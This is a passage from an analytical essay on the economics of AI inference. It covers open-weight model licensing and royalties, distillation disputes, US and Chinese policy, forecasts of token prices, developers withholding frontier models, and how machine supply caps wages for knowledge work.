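DeepSeek relies on low costs. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company set prices to recover its costs in ten months and that other hosts couldn't match those costs. But DeepSeek raised its prices in August, and Huxiu points out that this gave those hosts more room to profit.

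Other developers have started to charge the hosts. Their licenses still let companies use the models internally for free, but some require a separate agreement before a company can sell the output.

| Model | When a host needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | Never |
| MiniMax M3 | The product earns more than $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | The host and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months |
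| Qwen3.8-Max | The host and its affiliates earn more than $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Always |

The Kimi K3 threshold in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* applies to a seller's total revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. A big cloud company would therefore need an agreement before selling any tokens. Alibaba's license for Qwen3.8-Max also covers coding and office assistants, which compete with Alibaba's own products.

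A royalty raises hosts' break-even price. If serving a task costs a host $0.40 and the host must pay 30% of its revenue as a royalty, it has to charge at least $0.40 ÷ 0.7, or $0.57. In the earlier example, where a failure costs the buyer $20, the most a closed developer could charge per task would also rise, from $1.80 to $1.97.

Competition limits the royalty too. A host can serve a DeepSeek or Zhipu model without paying a royalty, so Moonshot can't charge more than Kimi's extra quality is worth to the host's customers. Hosts seem to have accepted Moonshot's pricing so far. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that several hosts charged close to Moonshot's own rates, although it had no evidence that Moonshot required this.

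License income is still small or unproven. Moonshot has agreements with some smaller clouds, including DigitalOcean, but in late August its talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were at an early stage. In China, the largest independent host had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, too little to require a license agreement for Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max.

### Governments and investors

China's government has reasons to want cheap models. At a conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and sharing. Stratechery interprets this as industrial policy, because widely available AI would benefit manufacturing and robotics, where China leads. Open weights also weaken the American developers' advantage. It is unclear how much the state contributes to training, and Alderson says only that the subsidies may be heavy. In Europe, the Swiss consortium mentioned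 earlier trained its national model on public supercomputers.

Investors can cover losses while a developer looks for customers. Interconnected recounts that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company published the weights of later ones. The resulting attention brought business and investors, and Moonshot may soon go public. But investors eventually expect their money back, so their funding only postpones the problem of paying for training. Zhipu's shares lost more than a third of their value when Kimi K3 came out, which suggests that investor support can weaken quickly.

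### Theories of openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses its fee and how open to be. In the first period, a customer builds a product on the developer's AI model. In the second, a rival offers an alternative, and the customer decides whether to switch.

Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, so the customer invests more in it and uses it more. But some of the published tools and information also make the rival's model easier to adopt. Experience works the other way, because a customer that knows one model well can adapt its next version more cheaply. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and are fully open, so the customer stays if:

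k × Q ≥ η

Q is how much the customer invested in adapting the first model, k is how strongly experience lowers later costs, and η is the developer's openness in the first period. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Effect of experience (k) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Profit | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
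| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | Switches |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 8.1 | Stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 9.5 | Stays |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer makes its model fully open and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. When it matters most, a low fee encourages so much use that the customer will stay even if the model is fairly open.

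A law that required full openness could backfire in the last case, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. With k at 0.26, the developer could no longer keep the customer at either fee, so it would charge 2.5 instead of 0.5. The customer would invest 42% less in the first period and only 4% more in the second. The total benefit to developers, customer and users would fall by about 3%.

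In this example, the trap occurs only within a narrow range of values. With k at 0.25, the same law would raise the total benefit by 6%. The trap can also disappear if customers can use their experience with one model to adapt another.

The theory doesn't fully explain who pays for training, because it leaves out the cost of training and assumes the developer controls the price of its model. A developer that publishes weights under the MIT License can't charge a high fee for long, because hosts will undercut it. The theory fits Kimi K3 better, since Moonshot's license gives the company some control over hosts.

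*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates the benefits of openness using data from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. It finds that immediate benefits covered less than half of immediate costs. It attributes the difference to what developers learn when others adapt their models, which helps them improve the next version.

This estimate assumes that developers chose the level of openness that was best for them, so it counts any benefit that the short-run figures don't explain as future value. If a company published weights to please its government or sell cloud services, the estimate could wrongly count those benefits as learning.

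### Changes of course in 2025 and 2026

Jamison and Yu also cite research by Habibi suggesting that developers have less reason to publish weights as their models approach the frontier. Meta's behavior fits this. It published its Llama models through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. It later published Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives as an example of a model that can run on a personal device.

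Alibaba, by contrast, published the weights of a model in its largest Qwen line, Max, for the first time on August 13, 2026. It had published many other Qwen models but had kept Max's weights private since 2024. Stratechery suspects that Xi's speech changed Alibaba's mind, because the company announced the plan two days after it. But the day before the speech, Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights, so Alibaba may have been keeping up with a competitor.

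Both Chinese models were close to the frontier, so developers will sometimes publish their best work. But both releases came with new limits on hosts, and Alibaba kept some features for itself. The French developer Mistral has also restricted commercial use of some models, but DeepSeek's licenses have become more permissive.

### Distillation and the cost of catching up

A developer that follows others spends less than the leader, which has to pay for experiments that fail. The follower can see which abilities are possible and copy published methods. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, for instance, have very similar designs. Both use about 100 billion of their 2 to 3 trillion weights for each token, and about three-quarters of the layers in each use related methods that reduce the work of processing long prompts.

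Followers can also use distillation, which means training their models on a better model's answers. This saves the most in the last stage of training, when a developer would otherwise have to build many practice tasks and ways to grade them. Closed developers forbid distillation in their terms of service, but they have trouble telling distillers from ordinary customers.

In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied this and credited its own design improvements, according to 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use Fable 5's public version. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

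The investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, quoted in Stratechery, argue that distillation doesn't fully explain China's lead in open models but shortens the expensive last step to the frontier. American developers of open-weight models have to follow the terms of service, so some learn from Chinese models instead. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Chinese models to begin the last stage of training its own open-weight model.

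The weakness of American open models is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, since America's best-funded developers mostly keep their weights private. No available study measures how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. Distillation probably accounts for a good part of the savings in late training but contributes much less to the underlying model, which still takes skilled researchers and many chips to build.

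If closed developers could stop distillation, the lag between open and closed models would probably grow, but followers would not stop catching up. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation in October. A longer lag in 2027 would suggest that distillation mattered, although new American limits on renting chips to Chinese users could also lengthen it.

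### The policy debate in Washington and Beijing

American officials have repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models and then held back. By June 2026, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration delayed to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering blacklisting Moonshot as well. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developers, and Zhou expected narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

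The White House also changed its position on safety testing. In early August, its plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). About a week later, it was reportedly preparing to include them (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026).

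Moonshot's new license could make an American ban easier because, as Interconnected argues, earning revenue exposes a model to regulation. A company that downloads free weights may only be receiving information, which the government might not have the power to restrict, but a host that signs a revenue-sharing contract is clearly doing business with a Chinese company.

The Chinese government hasn't settled its position either. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi supported openness and called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech. A capable open-weight model is hard to control because anyone can remove its safeguards.

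On December 3, DeepSeek set its own limits on releasing the weights of its most capable models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its new model with the best existing models.

| The new model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
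|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Risk analysis, safety measures, tests without outside safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| Equal to or above the leading closed models | Approval, plus documented evidence that the model is safely below DeepSeek's danger limits |

The strictest condition may apply to the models that would end the premium closed developers charge for higher quality. DeepSeek could still sell access to such a model, since online services are approved separately, but no other host could compete to serve it.

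The policy is based on dangerous abilities rather than general quality, so DeepSeek could still publish a model that matched closed ones at office work. It is less likely to publish one that matched them at programming, because programming overlaps with hacking. Hedlin reports that in July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities.

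### What happens to prices if releases stop

If developers stopped publishing weights, the price of tasks that existing open-weight models can do would keep falling, but more slowly, because hosts get most improvements in algorithms from new models. For science questions, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut costs 3.2-fold a year and better hardware 1.4-fold.

Suppose a task costs $0.40 on an open-weight model. After two years, it would cost about $0.02 if both trends continued and $0.20 if only hardware improved. The actual cost would probably fall between the two, because hosts could still improve their software and distill the published models into smaller ones.

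If open releases stopped, the gap in ability would also widen. A year later, by Mozilla's figures, the best closed models could handle tasks nearly eight times as long as the best open ones, up from 1.74 times.

The premium for a better model would grow with that gap. The table shows how much more a closed model could be worth per task in the earlier example, where a failure costs the buyer $20.

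| | Open model succeeds | Closed model succeeds | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task, releases continue | 97% | 99.5% | $0.50 |
| Old task, releases stop | 90% | 99.5% | $1.90 |
| New, harder task, releases stop | 20% | 90% | $14.00 |

If releases stopped, even a perfect closed model could earn a premium of only $2 on the old task. The premium on new tasks can be much larger, although a buyer won't pay more than the work is worth or than a person would charge to do it.

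Alderson worries that a few closed developers would then capture most of the value that users now receive. Whether that happens depends on how hard they compete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already sell small models at the same low price, and they could keep undercutting each other even without pressure from open-weight models. Prices would be more likely to rise if there were fewer developers or they stopped competing on price.

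Releases seem unlikely to stop completely, because companies publish weights for different reasons. A chip maker would still want cheap models even if Moonshot's royalties failed, and American developers could continue if Beijing tightened its rules. Developers will more likely keep publishing small and mid-sized models but release their best ones late, with royalties, or not at all. Routine work would then stay cheap, and closed developers could charge a premium on the hardest work for longer than the current lag of about four months.

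## Forecasts of the long-run price of inference

In economics, the long run is a period long enough for companies to build or retire capacity. For inference, that means the chip shortage no longer sets prices, and owners replace old chips only if they expect to recover the cost. The long-run price must therefore cover the cost of serving, including replacement chips and an ordinary return on the money invested in them. That is enough for a host that runs other companies' models, but a developer that keeps training new models must also recover its training costs.

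### How volume spreads the cost of training

For a developer, the lowest sustainable price is:

price per million tokens = serving cost per million tokens + training cost ÷ millions of tokens sold

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $0.40 per million tokens to serve.

| Tokens sold over the model's life | Training cost per million tokens | Lowest sustainable price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $50.00 | $50.40 |
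| 1,000 trillion | $5.00 | $5.40 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| 100,000 trillion | $0.05 | $0.45 |

At its late November 2026 rate, all of OpenRouter would process ten thousand trillion tokens in about 48 weeks. At ten times that volume, the developer needs to earn only 13% more per token than a host with no training costs.

Training costs are also rising, so the training cost per token falls only if token sales grow faster. For a model that costs three times as much to train as the last one, the training cost per token rises 50% if token sales double and falls 73% if they grow 11-fold. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use in Ramp's data on company payments recently grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold.

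The same condition can also be expressed as a share of revenue. A developer that spends half its revenue on training has to charge at least twice its serving cost, while one that spends a fifth has to charge at least 1.25 times its serving cost.

### Do current models pay for their training?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that each model earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for a bigger one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested this on the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. They estimate that OpenAI took in $6 billion from all its products and spent $4 billion on computing to serve them, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before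 GPT-5's launch.

At that rate OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but it replaced the model after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The four-month window for research spending is arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, and some of that research will also benefit later models.

OpenAI's margin was low partly because it used 40% to 50% of its inference computing on users who paid nothing. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, and it spent about $4.5 billion on computing for paying users, so its margin on those users was roughly 66%. Free service is a marketing cost that a host selling only to businesses doesn't have.

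Anthropic has come closer to covering all its costs. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, it had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, after training costs and about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations. Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Some of that expense should disappear when chips are no longer scarce, but some of the revenue will disappear too.

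Open weights also shorten the time a developer has to recover the cost of training. In an example from *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a model costs $10 billion to train and an open model matches it six months later. To break even by then, the developer would need to earn about $1.7 billion a month above serving cost.

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues that if developers couldn't raise the money for the next model, they would go on selling their existing ones. With no better model to replace them, these would stay on sale long enough to pay for more gradual improvements. The argument is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a developer whose rivals could still raise money.

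A reader commenting on that post explains how a company can have a healthy margin and still run short of cash. A developer with a 50% gross margin can use half its chips to serve customers and spend the profit on the other half, which it uses for research. But if it will have three times as many chips next year, and wants to use as many for research this year as it will use for customers next year, it would need 1.5 times its current total for research alone. Much of the burden of training therefore comes from rapid growth, and should ease when growth slows.

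### Gartner's forecast and the recorded trend

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in March that by 2030, running a language model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less than in 2025. It attributes the fall to better chips, model designs and utilization, among other things. Gartner expects providers to pass on only part of the savings to customers. The forecast compares models of the same size, which may differ in ability.

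A 90% fall over five years is about a 1.6-fold fall each year. The table compares this rate with the trends that Gundlach and colleagues used or estimated, showing what work that cost $1 in 2025 would cost in 2030 at each rate.

| Trend | Annual fall | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4× | $0.19 |
| Gartner, same size of model | 1.6× | $0.10 |
| Same benchmark score, low estimate | 5× | $0.0003 |
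| Same benchmark score, high estimate | 10× | $0.00001 |

Gartner forecasts a price decline only slightly faster than the hardware trend because it leaves out the largest saving, replacing a big model with a small one that does the same job. The forecast is probably much too cautious for a buyer with a fixed task. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, also reports that companies' average price per token fell 41% between March and September 2026, more than Gartner's forecast implies for a whole year.

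The price of a given level of benchmark performance can't keep falling at the same rate for five years. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a median decline of 50-fold a year from Epoch AI, which would make the same work about 300 million times cheaper by 2030. Long before that, models would reach the minimum size at which they can do the work, and other costs would matter more than the price of tokens.

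Gartner does not expect customers' bills to fall. It estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the cost per token fell tenfold, a company that switched from a chatbot to an agent would pay between half as much and three times as much per task as before.

In January, Gartner (2026) also predicted that resolving a customer service problem with generative AI would cost more than $3 by 2030. Tokens alone can hardly explain that figure, since $3 already buys 6 million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna. The forecast makes more sense if companies use much more expensive models or if most of the money goes to specialist staff, a cost Gartner mentions.

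Will Sommer, the analyst behind Gartner's March forecast, has also estimated that AI companies would need nearly $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2029 to meet investors' needs (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). With a 10% margin, he estimated, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030. If the industry's yearly revenue was around $50 billion when he made these estimates, the average price per token would have to fall at least 1,250-fold for both to hold. That is far more than a tenfold fall in cost, so the growth estimate is a poor guide to prices.

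At the optimistic end, the programmer jyn (2026), in *tokens too cheap to meter*, expects tokens to be as cheap as electricity within the decade, and ordinary computers to run models as good as today's best within three to six years. People could then do much of today's work without buying tokens, though the best models of that time might still be expensive.

Others expect prices to rise when subsidies end. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares AI companies with Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices and later had to make a profit. A price rise is a real risk for flat subscriptions, some of which cost far less than the tokens they include. It is less of a risk for tokens sold at list price, which usually already covers the cost of serving them.

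Forecasters have had mixed results so far. FutureSearch reviewed its own prediction that margins on inference would stay above 50% through 2025. The average across all models did, but the margin on the leading models did not. The average held up because sales shifted towards older, cheaper models and business contracts, not because infrastructure costs fell faster than prices, as FutureSearch had expected.

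### Low margins for everyone, or only for the losers?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that AI models will become low-margin infrastructure if the industry's current conditions continue after the shortage ends. Several developers, he says, use much the same science and training data and get much the same results. Nobody has found a network effect, in which a product gets better as more people use it and so pulls away from its rivals. Many jobs don't need the best model, and other companies can build the products that customers use. Evans doesn't forecast a price. He compares detailed forecasts of token prices to broadband forecasts made in 1998, which might have been right about the first year but could not predict the shape of the market.

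Evans thinks any other outcome would require a change, such as most developers dropping out, a model learning to do the work of a whole software product, or governments restricting open models. His best evidence is that Meta and xAI both returned to the top of the rankings within six months, which suggests that a well-funded company can still catch up.

Investors are betting against Evans. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May assumed gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Evans and the investors could both be right if Anthropic earns that money from finished products, but not if it mainly sells tokens.

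Ben Thompson of Stratechery also expects many kinds of AI work to become a commodity, but he thinks the leading developers will profit anyway because their costs are lowest. They reach each level of ability months before their competitors and spend those months making it cheaper to serve. By the time others catch up, the leaders can charge the market price and still make money. Thompson expects inference to grow much faster than training costs, so a small profit per task would add up.

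Suppose hosts can complete a task for $0.40 and the leader can do it for $0.30. If the price settles at $0.40, the leader has a 25% gross margin, which must cover training. On 10 billion tasks, that margin would be $1 billion. Thompson's forecast therefore depends on a lasting cost advantage and a very large number of tasks.

The low prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's smallest models support Thompson's view, assuming they aren't sold at a loss. The evidence for large models is weaker. Another estimate in the comments on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* puts the cost to serve the biggest closed models at 20 to 100 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro per output token. The estimate relies on rumored model sizes, but if it is roughly right, high serving costs explain much of the price of flagship models, and more chips won't make them cheap.

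Evans and Thompson largely agree about price. Both expect competition to bring it close to cost for work that several models can do. They disagree about whether anyone will have a big enough cost advantage to earn a good profit at that price.

### Premium products and a larger open market

Nathan Lambert expects the best models to stay expensive. In early 2026, he argued in his newsletter Interconnects that people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and said he would pay $2,000 a month himself. But he expects plain API sales to decline over the next five to ten years as developers put their best models into their own products first and offer them through APIs later. This would save scarce chips for the most profitable uses and make distillation harder. The few developers at the frontier would then resemble today's big cloud companies.

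So far there is little sign of the decay. Metered sales, including API sales, brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. There is more evidence that developers are moving into products, and that this can hurt their API sales. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI. A developer that competes with its own API customers may lose them before its products have replaced the income.

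Lambert also expects the open-model economy to become worth far more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with the money spread over many hosts, clouds and companies that adapt models. Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* makes the stronger prediction that open models will take most of the world's AI spending. It assumes that closed models keep their lead for only two to six months and that developers will keep publishing good weights. It also predicts that customers will use expensive models for planning and checking and cheap ones for everything else.

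That division of labor is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that open models get most of the money. Suppose a company buys 10% of its output tokens from a flagship at $40 per million and 90% from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at $0.60. The flagship still gets 88% of the spending. The open model would get more than half only if the flagship's share of tokens fell below 1.5% or its price fell sharply.

Gradient Flow's argument about control is stronger. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable, Anthropic cut off everyone, and some European buyers began to doubt whether they could build on American models. These buyers might choose open-weight models even if they cost the same. But Gradient Flow concedes that American models are still clearly ahead in coding agents, the use buyers have paid the most for.

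### Mobile data, chip factories, cloud and fiber

Evans compares AI with several older industries but warns that no analogy can predict how AI will turn out. The comparisons are still useful for checking whether the cost of producing more is similar and how hard it is for new companies to enter.

He finds mobile data the most helpful comparison. Traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and carriers have had to keep buying equipment to handle it, much as AI companies keep buying chips. Mobile networks now have yearly revenue of about $1 trillion, but their share prices have stayed flat, and companies further up the chain have captured the value. The comparison fails on ease of entry and on quality. Hosting could be even less profitable than running a mobile network, because a new host needs only model weights and rented chips, while a new carrier needs radio spectrum and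 a national network. But one carrier's data is as good as another's, so carriers can't charge anything like the premium that a better AI model earns.

Chip fabrication resembles training more than inference. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, and the number of companies at the leading edge has shrunk from dozens to one, TSMC. If training costs keep rising, the number of leading AI developers could shrink too. But the weights of a model nearly as good as the best are often available to download within months, and competitors can't copy TSMC's factory that way. Even with its near-monopoly, TSMC earned $53 billion last year, less than half as much as Apple.

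Lambert prefers the comparison to cloud computing. Three companies lead that market with good margins, although they have to keep buying servers. Their services differ, and a customer that has built its systems and stored its data with one of them can't easily leave. API sales don't have the same protection, because changing models often takes only a few lines of code, but an AI agent that holds years of a company's records and instructions might be similarly hard to replace.

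People who warn about overbuilding usually cite fiber-optic cable. Telephone companies laid far more of it in the 1990s than anyone needed, and because most of the cost was in digging, carrying more traffic afterwards cost little. Evans objects that AI companies are building to catch up with demand, and that more inference requires more chips.

That is right about the long run, but a glut could still push prices well below full cost. Owners have already paid for their chips, so when demand is weak they will accept any price that covers electricity. At the earlier figures of $1.70 an hour for the chip and $0.19 for power, electricity is about a tenth of the full cost. Long contracts have the same effect on developers. Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in computing deals, by value, can't be canceled. Anthropic would have to pay for that capacity whether or not it had customers,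 so it would have good reason to sell tokens cheaply. The glut would end sooner than the one in fiber did, though, because chips become obsolete within years, while cables last for decades.

### How many developers can stay at the frontier

If two developers sold equally good models and competed only on price, neither could charge enough above serving cost to pay for training, and eventually one would stop training new models. The number of developers therefore depends on how much buyers will pay above serving cost for the best models. If buyers pay a total of $60 billion a year above serving cost, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year, three developers can survive. If that cost rises to $30 billion, only two can, and they may then be able to raise their prices.

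Prices for the best models will also stay high only if those models keep improving. If progress stopped, open-weight models would catch up within months, and the price of the best models would fall towards serving cost. This would hurt developers less than it seems, because they would no longer need to spend so much on training. If progress continued but each improvement cost far more than the last, prices for the best models would stay high only as long as enough buyers had work that was worth the price.

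How long open models take to catch up with closed ones could depend on which open models buyers are allowed to use. An estimate on Lambert's podcast, Interconnects, put Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones and American open-weight models usually eight to nine months behind, although a recent American release was about six months behind. If American companies couldn't use Chinese models, closed developers might be able to charge those companies a premium for longer.

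### Models that developers don't sell

All these forecasts assume that developers sell their best models when they are ready. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Models already on sale are not affected, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

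Anthropic was already restricting sales of some models. Only approved customers in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but different safeguards. This fits Lambert's prediction that developers would hold back their best models, but Anthropic's stated reason is safety, not higher margins.

If a developer of closed models withholds new ones, its existing models should get cheaper over time, because it can't charge extra for quality once an open model matches them and it has nothing better to sell. A six-week delay would probably have only a small effect, since it is about a third of the four-month lag between open and closed models, but a year-long pause would matter much more.

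The effect also depends on what competitors do. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads the field. If OpenAI and Google keep releasing better models, they can collect the premium that Anthropic gives up, and buyers will hardly notice. If all three paused, the best available model would stop improving, and open-weight developers would have time to match it. Those developers might also slow down sooner, because they couldn't distill models that nobody sells. A joint slowdown is possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

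Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep a model to themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If a developer can earn $12 by selling an hour of chip time but save $20 in research costs by using that hour internally, it is better off not selling. Outside buyers would then have to pay at least $20 for the hour, however little the model cost to serve.

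Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors did not treat it as a serious loss of income. An early test of that view will come in spring 2027, when open-weight models should catch up with Fable 5.2 if the usual lag holds. If Anthropic has released nothing better by then, it will find it hard to keep charging $8 and $40 per million tokens.

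## How the price of knowledge work settles when machine supply expands

Knowledge work mainly produces information, such as a translation, a legal memo, a computer program or an answer to a customer. AI can now supply some kinds of it, as much as the available chips allow. How far its price falls depends partly on how much more of it people buy when it gets cheaper.

### A tenfold increase in supply

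Suppose people write a certain kind of report for $100 each, and machines then increase the number of reports for sale tenfold. The price has to fall until buyers want them all. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant ε, the new price is:

new price = old price × 10^(−1/ε)

The table also shows what happens if each report costs $5 to serve and sellers can add as much capacity as they like.

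| Elasticity | Price after a tenfold rise in supply | Total spending | Reports bought at $5 | Total spending at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 | Falls to a tenth | 4.5 times as many | Falls 78% |
| 1 | $10 | No change | 20 times as many | No change |
| 2 | $32 | Triples | 400 times as many | 20 times as much |

At an elasticity of 0.5, sellers would stop adding capacity at 4.5 times the original number of reports, because a tenfold increase would push the price to $1 and each report costs $5 to produce. At an elasticity of 2, sellers would still earn $27 on each report after a tenfold increase, so they would keep expanding until the price fell to $5. In the long run, cost sets the price and elasticity determines how many reports people buy, but the price can stay far above cost while capacity is short.

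This is the elasticity of demand for finished reports. It can differ from the elasticity of demand for tokens, since producing a report may also take a person's time.

### A ceiling on wages

The people who used to write these reports for $100 now compete with machines that do it for $5. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, turns this into a formula for the most they can earn. Zhu treats an AI agent as a way to convert chip time into work, and uses three quantities:

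- λ is the number of agent-hours that replace one hour of human work.
- k is the number of chip-hours that one agent-hour takes.
- r is the compute rental rate, the price of one chip-hour.

An employer can pay a person W for an hour of work or buy the same output from agents for λ × k × r. If W is higher, the employer uses only agents, and nobody has a job at that wage. If W is lower, the employer hires only people. An employer that uses both must be paying the same for each. So wherever people still do the task:

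W ≤ λ × k × r

In Zhu's central case, an agent works as well as a person (λ = 1), uses one chip-hour per hour (k = 1), and the chip rents for $2, so the wage can't exceed $2 an hour. Zhu also calculates the ceiling for other values.

| | Small model (k = 0.05, r = $2) | Leading model (k = 1, r = $2) | Leading model (k = 1, r = $5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent twice as productive as a person (λ = 0.5) | $0.05 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
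| Equally productive (λ = 1) | $0.10 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Person twice as productive (λ = 2) | $0.20 | $4.00 | $10.00 |

Few people will work for $2 an hour if they can earn more elsewhere, so in practice the ceiling means that people stop doing the task for pay. Their wages then depend on what other work they can find.

The formula also assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes. If they aren't, more agent work can make human work more valuable. In Zhu's more general version, if the elasticity of substitution is 2 and the ratio of agent-hours to human hours rises 100-fold, the human wage rises tenfold relative to the cost of an agent-hour. If that cost fell to a tenth of its starting level over the same period, the human wage would stay the same.

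Most jobs mix both kinds of task. Zhu gives the example of a junior paralegal who spends about 80% of the time on work that agents can do, such as extracting clauses from contracts, and a senior litigator who spends 30%. Zhu expects the paralegal's pay to fall and thinks the litigator's may rise. Employment could change even more than pay. If a law firm gives agents all the work they can do, it needs only a fifth as many paralegal hours per contract, so it will keep all its paralegals only if it takes on five times as many contracts.

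### Is $2 an hour realistic?

The weakest input is λ. Zhu bases it on studies in which people using AI saved 14% to 40% of their time, but these studies didn't measure how well an agent works alone. If an agent can't do a task at all, no number of agent-hours will replace a person, so there is no ceiling.

Zhu's figure for k is also rough, but a separate estimate comes fairly close to it. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, assumes that a busy agent generates 100 tokens a second and that an eight-chip server can run about 15 such agents, which works out to 0.53 chip-hours per agent-hour. The estimate treats cached input as free, though at list prices cached input made up more than two-thirds of the bill for Willison's day of coding with Claude Fable 5.

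The $2 hourly rental rate, typical for an H100 in 2024 and 2025, is out of date. By December 2026, a B200 rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. But a B200 does more work per hour than an H100, which lowers k, so the ceiling has risen by less than the rent.

List prices offer a check that doesn't need k or r. At 100 tokens a second, an agent generates 360,000 output tokens an hour.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output cost per agent-hour |
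|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | $0.60 | $0.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | $3.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $14.40 |

Input costs extra. Most of these amounts fall within Zhu's range, but Astra's is higher, perhaps partly because its price includes a large margin for the developer. Employers usually pay for the software around the model too. 01.me estimated that a complete "digital employee" cost the customer about $2,950 a month in early 2026, or $18 an hour for a 160-hour month. The chips, power and facilities behind it cost about $125 a month, or 78 cents an hour.

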